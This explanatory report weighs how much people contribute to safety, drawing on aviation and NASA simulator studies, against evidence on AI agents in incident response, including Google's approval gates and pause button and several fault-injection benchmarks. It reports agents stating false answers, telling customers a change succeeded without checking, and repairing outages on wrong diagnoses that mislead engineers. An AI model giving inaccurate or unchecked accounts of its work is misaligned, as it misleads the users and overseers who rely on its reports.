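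In *AI-Powered SRE for Autonomous Incident Response*, a panel discussion with Dhawan, Madduri and colleagues, Goutham Rao says that people who repeat a task get tired and miss things, while GPUs, the chips that run AI models, do not. His company, NeuBird, sells AI agents for incident response. His claim is true, but an agent can still get worse during a long job, because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once and a long investigation produces a lot of it. Google's engineers keep each step short so that their agent doesn't lose track or start making things up. A company can also hand the job to a fresh copy of the agent, but that copy has only the notes to work from, like a nurse starting a shift.

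The greatest apparent advantage of AI agents is that many copies can work at once. Extra copies cost money (Anthropic's groups of agents use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat), but the cost hardly matters in a serious outage. The more serious objection is that the copies may all make the same mistake.

### Why copies of one model may fail alike

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks such as shopping and managing content on websites. The model completed an average of 65.3 per cent of them per attempt. If every task were equally hard and each attempt were independent, at least one of four attempts would succeed about 98.5 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 72.4 per cent. When the model failed a task once, it usually failed it all four times, so extra copies of the model would have helped much less than their number suggests.

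This doesn't prove that copies of a model are worse in this respect than a group of people. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that agreement can look excessive because some questions are harder than others. If a task is nearly impossible, four different people will fail at it too. A fair comparison would test four copies and four people on the same tasks.

People's mistakes are not independent either. Early in her career, Leveson and John Knight had programmers write separate versions of the same program, in the hope that a fault in one would not appear in the others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts. It also describes a newer study of programs written by twelve AI models, in which a majority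 vote among five gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

Those were different models. Two copies of one model have had identical training, so they should be more alike than two programmers from the same university. In theory, institutions that share a model have perfectly correlated errors, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). In practice, random variation makes the copies differ somewhat, but probably more in how they carry out a plan than in what they know. For instance, Palcuie's agent always mistakes one particular fault for a shortage of servers.

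A company could instead buy agents from several suppliers, which should help, though less than one might hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Better agents will make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder for another agent to catch.

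The problem can extend beyond one company. In *What do we do, now that we're happy?*, Murphy (2025) expects organisations with unstable systems to rely more on central platforms with "correlated ways of responding". Suppose a thousand shops use the same agent when the public website goes down, and none has a stored copy of the library. Every agent might switch to the same backup website within a minute and overload it. Each would have adapted sensibly, but together they would be working at cross-purposes. Human engineers would find the backup too, but over an hour or so, and some would have tried something else or been away from their desks.

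A company can at least correct shared mistakes everywhere at once. If an engineer discovers that the agent misreads a certain graph, a better model or a new instruction reaches every copy the same day, whereas people have to learn the correction one by one. This works for faults that somebody has already found, so it helps least with the surprises that resilience engineers care about.

### What operators have built

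Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe how Google uses agents to keep its services running. Google's AI Operator is the first to respond to an alert. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents, and picks a remedy. If the alert has not cleared after a set period, it investigates again and forms a new plan. If it can't find the cause, or the situation falls outside its safe limits, it calls an engineer and hands over a record of what it has tried.

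Google ranks autonomy from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where the system handles incidents from start to finish, including those that no simple procedure covers. AI Operator works at levels 2 and 3. An engineer has to approve its remedies for critical operations, but it can act alone on minor incidents. At level 3, people still handle novel situations that take several steps to resolve.

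The agent also can't change Google's systems directly. It sends its request to separate software, which does a dry run of the action and checks, among other things, that it relates to an open incident. If the risk looks unusually high, the software sends the action to an engineer for approval, even if the agent could normally take it on its own. Engineers can also pause all the agents' actions at once with a "Red Button".

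These limits leave the agent much freer to investigate than to act. It can form its own theories about a failure, but it must choose remedies from a list of approved tools, such as moving traffic away from a data centre or adding capacity. An agent with these limits on flight 232 might have worked out that uneven thrust would turn the aircraft, but had no approved tool for applying it. The limits are probably right for Google, since a wrong action could take down services that millions of people use, and an engineer can take over within minutes. But because of them, Google's experience provides little evidence of how well agents improvise remedies.

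Google's way of testing the agent has a similar effect. Every night, engineers run it on recent real incidents and compare its remedy with one from a reference set. Human experts have checked the best of these reference remedies. The agent's remedy counts as correct only if it matches exactly, down to the version of the software involved. Requiring an exact match is a sensible way to catch vague answers, but it would also mark an agent wrong for a different remedy that worked just as well.

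Papapanagiotou and colleagues say AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but they do not report how often it was right. They give figures for two other tools, which help engineers investigate. One suggests a likely cause and reduced the average time to bring an incident under control by 10 per cent. The other assembles the relevant graphs and records, and reduced that time by about 44 per cent for the incidents it supports. Both figures describe people working with AI assistance, and both are averages, so they mostly reflect common incidents. Google's stated aim for autonomous repair is also to deal with "routine, predictable incidents". A tool could save a lot of time on these and still be useless, or even misleading, in a rare incident that nobody expected.

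iLert's figures are weaker still. Yildiz wants a diagnosis within four minutes, against the 10 to 45 minutes he thinks people usually need, but that comparison rests on conversations with customers and his own experience. iLert measures how long its agent takes. It cannot reliably measure whether the diagnosis was correct, because customers seldom press the button to tell it.

Companies that use agents describe a similar division of labour. At Grainger, an American industrial supplier, one agent watches the company's software logs and another watches how the software adds and removes capacity. Pavan Madduri, an engineer there, told the panel that the agents compare what they find and draft a change to the settings. The engineer on call wakes up, checks the draft and approves it. Madduri gives no figures for how often the drafts are right.

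Alina Astapovich, an engineer at the audiobook service Storytel, warned on the same panel against releasing such changes without a review, even at three in the morning. An AI tool might blame a problem on the failure of a group of servers that the company shut down three years ago, because the documentation still mentions them. An engineer who had been there at the time would know better, but a new one might make the same mistake.

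## How much of safe performance people account for

An employer who replaces people with agents needs to know how much those people contributed to safety. Hollnagel and Woods credit people with much of safe performance, but neither has measured the effect. Researchers have tried to measure it mostly in aviation, where flight recorders capture ordinary flights as well as ones that go wrong.

The word "main" could refer to how often people adjust their work, or to how many more accidents would happen if they stopped. Showing that adjustments are frequent is much easier than showing that they prevent accidents.

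### NASA's interviews and flight records

In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) asked what existing records could show about how people keep flying safe. Analysts had found human error in up to 80 per cent of accidents, and Uber had concluded in 2016 that air taxis should become fully autonomous as quickly as possible. NASA was also planning to automate more of the work. Holbrook and colleagues objected that hardly anyone recorded what pilots and controllers did on flights that went well, so nobody could say how safe flying would be without them.

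Researchers interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe something unplanned that had happened during routine work. The pilots described slowing down for the aircraft ahead, planning a diversion before they needed one, and listening to other crews on the radio for early signs of trouble. Some of these actions helped only other people. For example, a crew that has hit a bird may announce it on the shared frequency to warn the aircraft behind.

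The team also questioned 12 air traffic controllers with an average of 33 years' experience. Ten said they adapted at least once in every session at their position, and a controller works several sessions in a shift. Seven said that at least once a day they made decisions that no written procedure specified. The researchers had begun by giving the controllers a presentation on resilience engineering, which weakens this evidence, because people who have just heard resilient work described will probably find more of it in their own.

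The team then looked for traces of such behaviour in flight recorder data. One analysis used 1,000 flights, half of which were going too fast when they descended through 1,000 feet. A machine-learning program identified which earlier conditions tended to lead to the excess speed. The researchers then searched the other 500 flights for moments when the program's risk estimate was high and then low again. On one flight the pilot had selected a lower speed, and on another the pilot had slowed the descent. These look like timely corrections, but the researchers give only the two examples and don't say how common they were. Both corrections also used techniques that pilots learn in basic training.

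The other analysis covered 980 departures from Barcelona. Before take-off, pilots must check the rudder and other control surfaces by moving them through their full range, but they can choose when. About half did the check at the same turn, onto the taxiway beside the runway, and nobody did it before starting to taxi. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that pilots save the check for a moment when they have attention to spare. This is a good example of people organising their work in a way no procedure specifies, but the analysis doesn't show that the timing made any flight safer.

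The researchers acknowledge that they had little time, used data they could get quickly, and mostly studied individuals rather than teams. They also note that flight recorders show what a pilot did but not why. They found that the industry keeps detailed records of errors but very few of helpful adjustments, partly because controllers regard adapting as "what they get paid to do". The study supports the claim that people adjust their work all the time, but the team did not try to estimate how many accidents these adjustments prevent.

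### Where the figure of 157,000 interventions comes from

Holbrook (2019), the leader of the same project, seems to supply the missing number in a set of slides, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. He started from Boeing's worldwide figures for 2007 to 2016, which show 244 million departures and 388 accidents. He combined these with estimates from other sources that crews deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20 per cent of normal flights and that human error plays a part in 80 per cent of accidents.

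| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flights without an accident | 244,000,000 − 388 | 243,999,612 |
| Those on which the crew dealt with a malfunction | 20% of 243,999,612 | 48,799,922 |
| Accidents involving human error | 80% of 388 | 310 |
| Interventions per human-error accident | 48,799,922 ÷ 310 | about 157,000 |

Holbrook called this "a thought experiment" and used it effectively to show how much people overlook when they study only accidents. In NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), his team still called it a thought exercise, but wrote that pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" more than 157,000 times for every accident that human error contributed to. The article ran in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union that campaigns to keep at least two pilots in every airliner's cockpit.

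An intervention may be as small as switching off a faulty pump while another pump does the same job. Crews probably deal with most malfunctions by following a checklist, and many of the faults would have done no harm if left alone until landing. The ratio therefore doesn't show that pilots prevented 157,000 accidents for each one they helped to cause.

The ratio also compares every malfunction that a crew handled, however minor, with only those errors that ended in an accident. It leaves out the far larger number of errors that somebody corrected or that had no consequences. A fairer ratio would compare all interventions with all errors, or prevented accidents with accidents that people caused.

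Much of the figure's size reflects how rare accidents are. There were about 629,000 safe flights for every accident, and multiplying by 20/80, from the two percentages, reduces this to a quarter. If more reliable engines halved the number of accidents and the percentages stayed the same, the figure would double without pilots doing anything differently.

The most serious problem is that nobody knows what would have happened on the same flights without a crew. But the figure is useful as a threshold. If more than one in 157,000 of these interventions prevented an accident, crews prevented more accidents than human error contributed to. If one in 10,000 did, crews prevented nearly 4,900 accidents in ten years, compared with the 310 that human error contributed to. Crews seem very likely to pass this threshold on today's aircraft, because engineers designed them assuming that a crew would deal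 with such faults. An aircraft designed to fly without a crew would have to handle many of these faults itself, and the calculation doesn't measure how well it would do so.

### Why so few arrivals follow the published path

Holbrook and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports. Many airports publish arrival routes that specify where an aircraft should fly and how high it should be at each point. Only 12.4 per cent of the flights stayed within 300 feet of every height restriction and within a mile of the route's centre line throughout.

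This is a large gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. A supporter of Safety-II might see millions of useful adaptations, while someone more worried about discipline might see a profession drifting away from its procedures. The figure is compatible with both interpretations because it includes departures from the path whether a crew was avoiding a thunderstorm, taking a shortcut offered by a controller, or had begun its descent too late. Holbrook and colleagues accept that the reasons are unknown.

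Complete compliance is also a demanding standard. If a route had 20 restrictions and flights met each one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 12 per cent of flights would meet all 20.

Outcomes can't distinguish adaptation from drift either, because almost every flight lands safely whatever its reason for leaving the path. Leveson warns that people can move closer to danger for a long time while nothing goes wrong. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to match each departure from the path with the weather, the traffic and the controller's instructions at that moment, then check whether leaving the path gave the aircraft more or less room for error.

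### Two pilots compared with one

NASA and the FAA came closer to a controlled comparison by giving the same failures to different crews in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. Thirty-six pilots from five airlines, in 18 crews, flew between Denver and Albuquerque and faced six kinds of failure over two days. In some runs both pilots were on duty, in others one was resting when the failure occurred and had to return, and in others one pilot flew alone throughout.

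*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, 2017) reports what happened when one of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems leaked. The leak was much less serious than the failure on flight 232, because either of the two main systems can power all the flight controls. Warning lights showed the pilots what had failed, and their handbook had a checklist for it. There were six runs for each crew condition.

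Crews with both pilots on duty took 0.9 minutes on average to start the right checklist. Crews with one pilot resting and pilots flying alone took about three times as long. For crews with a resting pilot, most of the difference came from a two-minute delay that the researchers imposed before that pilot could return. Pilots flying alone had to control the aircraft by hand while they looked for the checklist, because the failure had disconnected the autopilot. The number of pilots made no significant difference to how long the checklist took to finish once it was started.

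Two of the pilots flying alone lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One meant to hold his altitude but selected the wrong autopilot mode and descended almost 2,000 feet before he noticed. The other was working through the checklist when the aircraft began a descent he had not expected, though air traffic control had cleared it. The aircraft descended 12,000 feet in nearly ten minutes before he switched on the remaining autopilot. A second pilot would probably have noticed both descents sooner.

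Having a second pilot did not fully protect against mistakes. In one run, the captain returned from resting, assumed his first officer had already done part of the checklist, and missed two items. One was turning off the pumps, and leaving them on could have led to a fire.

All 18 runs ended in a safe landing. Pilots flying alone rated the situation's safety as unacceptable, with a median of 5 on a scale where 7 was the worst, while crews of two rated it acceptable. The ratings may be right, but the landings are weak evidence for or against them. If a pilot flying alone crashed after one in ten such failures, six runs would still all end safely more than half the time.

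A failure of the airspeed instruments is a better test of adaptability, because the crew first has to work out which readings are wrong. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) examined such a failure in the same simulator, again varying the number of pilots. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises NASA's results for the experiment as a whole. Every run ended safely, even those with one pilot. Crews of two used checklists more accurately and controlled the flight path better, while pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload and dropped some tasks. Pilots made errors under all three conditions.

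Other research suggests that people do not reliably recover well from airspeed failures. Werfelman (2023) describes a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to such a failure. NASA's *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents* reports that these failures can still confuse highly skilled pilots, even after airlines and the FAA have developed training for them. How well a pilot recovers seems to depend a lot on who the pilot is and what they have practised.

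The simulator experiment measures what the second pilot adds in a cockpit designed for two. It included no flights without a pilot, and none in which a more capable machine replaced the second pilot. The NASA researchers thought that existing automation could not support a pilot flying alone, and that airlines would need new systems before reducing crews.

### Long flights with one pilot awake

European researchers have studied a more limited change, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that a level of safety equivalent to having both pilots in the cockpit "can currently not be demonstrated". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which commissioned the work, accepts this conclusion and plans to first develop better cockpit technology for two-pilot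 crews.

A second pilot can see that a colleague is sweating, closing his eyes or making illogical inputs, and can ask what is wrong. Rutten and colleagues found that eye trackers and similar devices detect such problems later and less accurately than a colleague does. A second pilot also catches mistakes. In one simulator run, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency alone made an error in choosing an airport to divert to, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned. The researchers also worried about how well a pilot can think just after waking.

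Most of these contributions are monitoring and checking. They depend on paying attention and knowing how a healthy colleague behaves, and they seldom require people to invent anything.

Rutten and colleagues did not show that flying with one pilot awake is more dangerous. In one of their experiments, crews responded equally well to an engine fire whether or not one pilot had been resting, although only a few pilots took part. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would make up for the absent second pilot. Their conclusion is a good reason for a regulator to wait, but we can't use it to estimate how many accidents the second pilot prevents.

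A second pilot may be able to do some of the job from outside the cockpit. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, describe an experiment that put the first officer in a separate room with a copy of the controls and a voice link. The crews performed about as well as they did side by side, though they preferred sitting together and were sometimes unsure who had done what.

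### How much of it is improvisation

In their report for the FAA, Sarter and colleagues examined 14 accidents, including flight 232, in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. They sorted the pilots' contributions using a framework with three kinds of performance. *Skill-based* performance is practised and nearly automatic, such as keeping the wings level. *Rule-based* performance means recognising a familiar situation and applying a known response, such as a checklist. *Knowledge-based* performance means reasoning from an understanding of how things work when no known response fits.

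The framework helps separate improvisation from the rest of what people do. Starting the hydraulic checklist was rule-based, while the crew of flight 232 relied on knowledge when they learned to steer with the engines. Sarter and colleagues add that pilots have to recognise when a checklist doesn't quite fit the situation and adapt it, which lies somewhere between the two.

Sarter and colleagues conclude that pilots contribute in all of these ways. On ordinary days, pilots mostly use practised skills to cope with changing conditions. When something unexpected happens, they need to work out new solutions, often by trial and error. Sarter and colleagues expect hidden faults and unforeseen combinations of failures to keep pilots necessary even with advanced technology. That may be right, but they chose the 14 accidents because the crews had done well, so the cases cannot show how often crews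 succeed. They also attribute the good outcomes partly to calmness, good communication and favourable conditions, not all of which a crew controls.

The simulator crews improvised too, though on a smaller scale. Some used uneven engine thrust to help balance the fuel or counter a rudder fault. Others knew of a suitable airport that airlines seldom use, or realised that losing the generators would affect cabin pressure, which their checklist did not mention. This improvisation was useful, but the crews relied mainly on checklists and ordinary flying.

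The controllers' answers to NASA's questionnaire broadly support this. Eleven of the 12 said they anticipated needs for planning and coordination at least once a day. Ten said they used their judgement to improvise on standard procedures at least daily, but only five said they invented workarounds that often. Improvisation was therefore common if the word includes small changes to a familiar procedure, but less common if it means only new solutions.

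Software engineers may improvise more. In 2017, engineers from several companies, including IBM and Etsy, met Woods and other researchers to examine outages they had handled. The resulting STELLA report describes faults that had been present for weeks or months until some minor event set them off. The faults arose from unanticipated interactions between components, so the engineers had to work out what was happening as they went along. They searched for clues, suggested explanations and consulted colleagues who knew other parts of the system.

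This work is mostly knowledge-based. A likely reason is that a company can fix a familiar software fault permanently or automate the response to it, so a larger share of the remaining faults are new. But the workshop examined only a handful of outages, so it can't show how often engineers fail or make an outage worse, or how many faults automatic safeguards handle before anyone notices.

### What size of contribution the evidence supports

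Even with perfect records, it would be hard to say what percentage of safety people account for, because people and equipment protect against the same accidents. Suppose an airline industry has a million serious faults. Backup systems deal with 99 per cent of them, and crews deal with 99 per cent of the remaining 10,000, so there are 100 accidents. Without the crews there would be 10,000. If the crews could handle 99 per cent of all the faults, there would also be 10,000 accidents without the backup systems. Each safeguard would then prevent 99 per cent of the accidents that would happen without it, so neither would be the main source of safety.

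The 737 experiment is an example of this overlap. The crews handled the leak well, but they could do so because a second hydraulic system still moved the controls and a second autopilot was available.

It therefore makes more sense to ask how many more accidents would happen if a particular machine took over a particular job. Without crews, today's airliners with today's automation would probably have a great many more. Crews have to deal with a malfunction on roughly one flight in five, and even a trained pilot working alone struggled with some tasks that two pilots managed easily. But this judgement applies only to aircraft built for crews. None of these studies estimates the number of accidents for an aircraft built to fly without a crew, or compares a crew with an AI agent.

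The evidence also supports "main" in the weaker sense that people take part in most of the recoveries researchers have studied closely. But researchers have mostly studied situations where people were present, and interviews don't capture recoveries that a backup system makes without anyone noticing.

Improvisation, in the strict sense of finding a new solution, seems to be a small part of what pilots contribute, though no study has measured its share. In the records, pilots mostly contribute by following checklists, checking each other's work and adjusting familiar routines. A machine could probably take over the checklists most easily, because they are already written down. Improvisation is rarer but may still prevent a disproportionate number of deaths, because pilots need it when the backup systems have failed and no checklist applies.

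## How agents perform when conditions depart from plan

Researchers test how AI agents handle unexpected problems by staging small ones, since nobody will burst an aircraft's engine to find out whether an agent can land it. In some tests, they give an agent a task it can normally do, break something while it works, and check whether it still gets the right result. Other tests put the agent in charge of a failing computer service or in a game whose rules it has never seen.

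### What a fair test needs

A test of adaptability needs a disturbance that nobody prepared the agent for. If the agent's instructions explain what to do when a file is missing, deleting the file only tests robustness. The agent also needs a chance to notice the problem, as Leveson requires of any controller. Evaluators must also score the outcome, because an agent can respond sensibly to a fault and still leave the customer on the wrong flight.

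Agents can miss a problem because they don't check for it before acting. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests customer service agents for a shop and an airline by feeding them false information. In one case, the agent changes a reservation and the system reports success, but the reservation stays as it was. The agent can discover this by looking the reservation up again, but it may not do so before telling the customer the flight has changed. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also came across evidence against it. It saw that evidence in time in only 17 of those runs. In the other 27, it had not checked first, which is a different failing from ignoring evidence and needs a different remedy.

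*Retention* is the agent's success rate with the disturbance divided by its success rate without it. If an agent completes 80 per cent of its tasks on ordinary days and 52 per cent when a tool breaks, its retention is 52 ÷ 80, or 0.65. Dividing separates the effect of the disturbance from the agent's ordinary failures. But an agent that completes 10 per cent of its tasks whatever happens has a retention of 1 and is still too unreliable to put on call, so an employer also needs to know the success rates.

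Even in a carefully designed test of this kind, the disturbance surprises only the agent, because the test's designer thought of it, wrote the code that causes it and usually made sure that a solution existed. The crew of flight 232 had no assurance that there was a solution. Retention therefore measures how an agent copes with events that are new to it but familiar to engineers, such as a service that stops answering. It may overstate how well the agent would cope with something new to everyone. NASA's simulator experiments with pilots have the same weakness.

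### Broken tools, altered screens and distracting faults

Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated services, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, each tested with and without lengthy reasoning before acting. In most runs, one tool call went wrong, typically around the third step. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or returned a plausible but wrong value. Later calls worked normally, so the agent could always recover.

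The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a wrong value. Both figures overstate how often the agents detected the faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of runs in which Kraishan had broken nothing, partly because the simulated services produce errors of their own. Telling the agents to check every result did not change how often they noticed problems.

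Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as an undisturbed run by the same model. The test is strict because a good workaround might leave the records in a different but acceptable state. Two undisturbed runs matched only 63.3 per cent of the time. When a tool disappeared, the figure fell to 39.9 per cent, or 0.63 of the undisturbed rate. The other three faults made no clear difference. That result is less reassuring for the wrong values, because this fault changed what the agent read but not the underlying records, so an agent could have told a customer the wrong balance and still counted as recovered.

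The versions that reasoned at length noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. On these figures, a manager would be wrong to take such an agent's change of approach as a sign that it had understood the problem.

Kaynar and colleagues graded what agents told the user at the end, which reveals errors that Kraishan's score can miss. They tested four agents in 2,100 runs with a fault, and designed every task so that there was another way to reach the answer. The best agent, running on DeepSeek-V4, gave the right answer in 67.6 per cent of runs, and the worst, on a small Llama model, in 18.9 per cent. In the other runs, the agent either admitted that it had no answer or stated a false one. In one run that ended in a false answer, a tool returned only half the rows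 of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered in 62.9 per cent of runs, almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but it stated a false answer in 19.0 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4. An employer who compared only their recovery rates would probably choose on price. For the insulin round, the difference in false answers matters far more, because a nurse can deal with an agent that reports it cannot tell which trays have arrived.

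The kind of fault affected how often agents gave false answers more than the choice of model did. Incomplete but plausible data led to a false answer in 38.3 per cent of runs. When agents were denied access to a file, they admitted failure in 78.1 per cent of runs and reached the right answer in only 6.6 per cent, so they rarely found the alternative route to it. Employers often want an agent to stop when it is denied access, but an agent that stops has not adapted to the fault.

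Some of these weaknesses are in the software around the model and are fairly easy to reduce. Kaynar and colleagues added a stronger model as a monitor, which did part of a second pilot's job, and code that compared the agent's answer with the data it had retrieved. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent, and false ones fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. Woo and colleagues found that five of six open models repeated a request after a temporary error in at most 37 per cent of cases, although this was the right response. When the software restated the error in a new message with a sentence of advice, success on a test with broken tools rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. A low score may therefore reflect how the software reports a fault to the agent as well as the agent's ability to handle it.

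Agents cope better with changes that leave the task intact. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary programs through the screen, and made cosmetic changes to what the screen showed. Claude's success rate fell from 70.2 to 67.5 per cent and GPT-5's from 57.6 to 56.1. The altered condition combined one run on the original screens with two on changed ones, so the true losses are probably somewhat larger. Consistency fell more than the average success rate. Claude succeeded in all three runs on 61.2 per cent of tasks without the changes and 55.7 per cent with them. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) altered the tasks themselves, and success fell from 96.9 to 88.1 per cent, though the models it tested are now old.

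In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) disturbed agents that were repairing a live computer service. Every five minutes, two unrelated faults, such as a program restarting or the network slowing down, appeared for two minutes and then cleared up by themselves. The agents were Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, and Stratus, a research agent built for repairing services. Success here means both finding the cause and fixing the fault.

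| What changed | Agent | Success without it | Success with it | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | GPT-5 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 0.97 |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | Claude | 70.2% | 67.5% | 0.96 |
| Altered tasks | Agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 96.9% | 88.1% | 0.91 |
| Unrelated faults during a repair | Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | 27.4% | 26.7% | 0.97 |
| Unrelated faults during a repair | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 53.7% | 0.88 |
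| Unrelated faults during a repair | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 45.9% | 0.86 |
| Unrelated faults during a repair | Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 39.6% | 0.72 |
| A tool disappears | Six models, pooled | 63.3% | 39.9% | 0.63 |

Retention is not enough by itself to judge an agent. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 kept nearly all of its performance, but that performance was poor. The others lost the most when the disturbance removed something the agent needed or offered a misleading clue. The repair agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the distraction, a form of fixation that also affects people. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 30 tasks that an agent completed normally but failed after a change to its inputs. Agents rarely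 questioned the altered inputs and often passed the errors on.

None of the agents in the table ran on a model as recent as GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, so today's best agents may do considerably better. No people took these tests, so the figures can't show whether an engineer's retention would be higher.

### Diagnosing and repairing failing computer services

Incident response is a natural test of adaptability, because engineers automate the familiar repairs and many of the remaining faults are new. Most tests of agents cover only diagnosis. In Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), agents have to name the causes of 335 failures in three business systems, using records of those failures. In January 2025 the best agent was right 11.34 per cent of the time. By August 2026, *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reported 44.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 46.1 per cent for the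 Chinese model GLM-5.2, both working through Codex.

Results on this test depend heavily on the set-up. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) reports scores of only 10.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 10.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5. A likely reason is that these models received one prepared prompt for each failure, while the agents in the August study could search the records and follow up what they found. If that is right, the agents in the August study did better mostly because they could investigate, and a company that gives its agent only a summary of an outage may be leaving out information the agent needs.

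Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests whether agents can identify the causes of 59 incidents in services that run on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero for that attempt. Otherwise, its score is the share of its named causes that were correct. At the launch in May 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47 per cent. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2 per cent. Longer investigations did not help. In the May results, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 83 steps and scored 30 per cent. Models that kept investigating tended to list symptoms as causes.

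Both of these tests use stored records, so the agent can't try a repair and see what happens, as it can in SREGym. Clark and colleagues built SREGym's 90 problems in running services. Of these, 34 came from older test suites and 13 involved kinds of failure that those suites lacked. The older problems are no longer very demanding. On the *Leaderboard* for AIOpsLab, one of those suites, an agent using GPT-4 averages 78.75 per cent.

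The agents did much worse on the new kinds of failure. Without distractions, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8 per cent of the older problems but 28.2 per cent of the new ones. Codex fell from 57.8 to 15.4 per cent, and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 from 63.7 to 17.9. The ratios of new to old are 0.46, 0.27 and 0.28, but they don't strictly measure retention, because the problems differ and many engineers might fail the new ones too. The sample is also small, with 39 attempts per agent at the new problems. Claude Code did better on these with distractions, at 48.7 per cent, than without, probably mostly by chance.

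One of the new problems was a disk that sometimes failed to read data. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed examining the disk. Another kind was a *metastable* failure, which sustains itself after its trigger has disappeared. In one, a hotel booking service gave up on any request after 50 milliseconds and retried it up to 30 times. A brief shortage of computing power made requests time out, and the retries then kept the service overloaded. To explain this, an agent has to connect the timeout and retry settings with the limit on computing power. The agents usually found one or the other, but none connected the two on any of these problems.

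Agents were better at repairing failures than at diagnosing them. Claude Code fixed 74.4 per cent of the new failures but correctly diagnosed 38.5 per cent. Across all 90 problems, agents that had misdiagnosed a failure still repaired it between 22 and 62 per cent of the time, depending on the agent. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that happened to work. Otherwise they saw that the failure persisted, formed a new theory and tried again. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

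This is probably the best evidence in these tests that agents adapt in live work, because nobody told them their diagnosis was wrong. They learned it from how the service behaved, much as the crew of flight 232 learned to steer by watching how the plane responded to the throttles. Clark and colleagues credit Stratus's high repair rate to a mechanism that undoes a failed attempt before the next one. When an agent makes a repair without a correct diagnosis, engineers who read its report will believe the wrong explanation, and the score does not count that harm.

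### What engineers who use agents report

Palcuie gives a similar account of agents at Anthropic. He now asks Claude to investigate before he opens his own dashboards. In one incident, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and had no on-call training asked the agent to check the logs. It found the file and line where the program was crashing before Palcuie had read two pages of the logs.

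Claude is less reliable at working out causes. Its servers keep intermediate results in a cache so that they don't have to reprocess a whole conversation for every new word. If the cache is lost, the servers have to redo much of that work. On Palcuie's graph, the number of requests roughly doubles when the errors begin, and then both fall together. Claude concludes each time that demand has risen and the company needs more servers. But the loss of the cache caused the extra load, and the engineers need to find out why it was lost. Palcuie has corrected Claude six or seven times. Its instructions include a note about this fault, but he expects it to make the same kind of mistake in 99 other situations.

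*Claude can't save itself* (2026), a summary of The Register's report on the talk, describes the agent as "constantly mistaking correlation with causation." That may be a little strong, because Palcuie's main evidence is one recurring fault. He also says a new colleague would misread the graph the same way, and experienced engineers struggle with such graphs every day. Experienced engineers do have the advantage of remembering previous outages.

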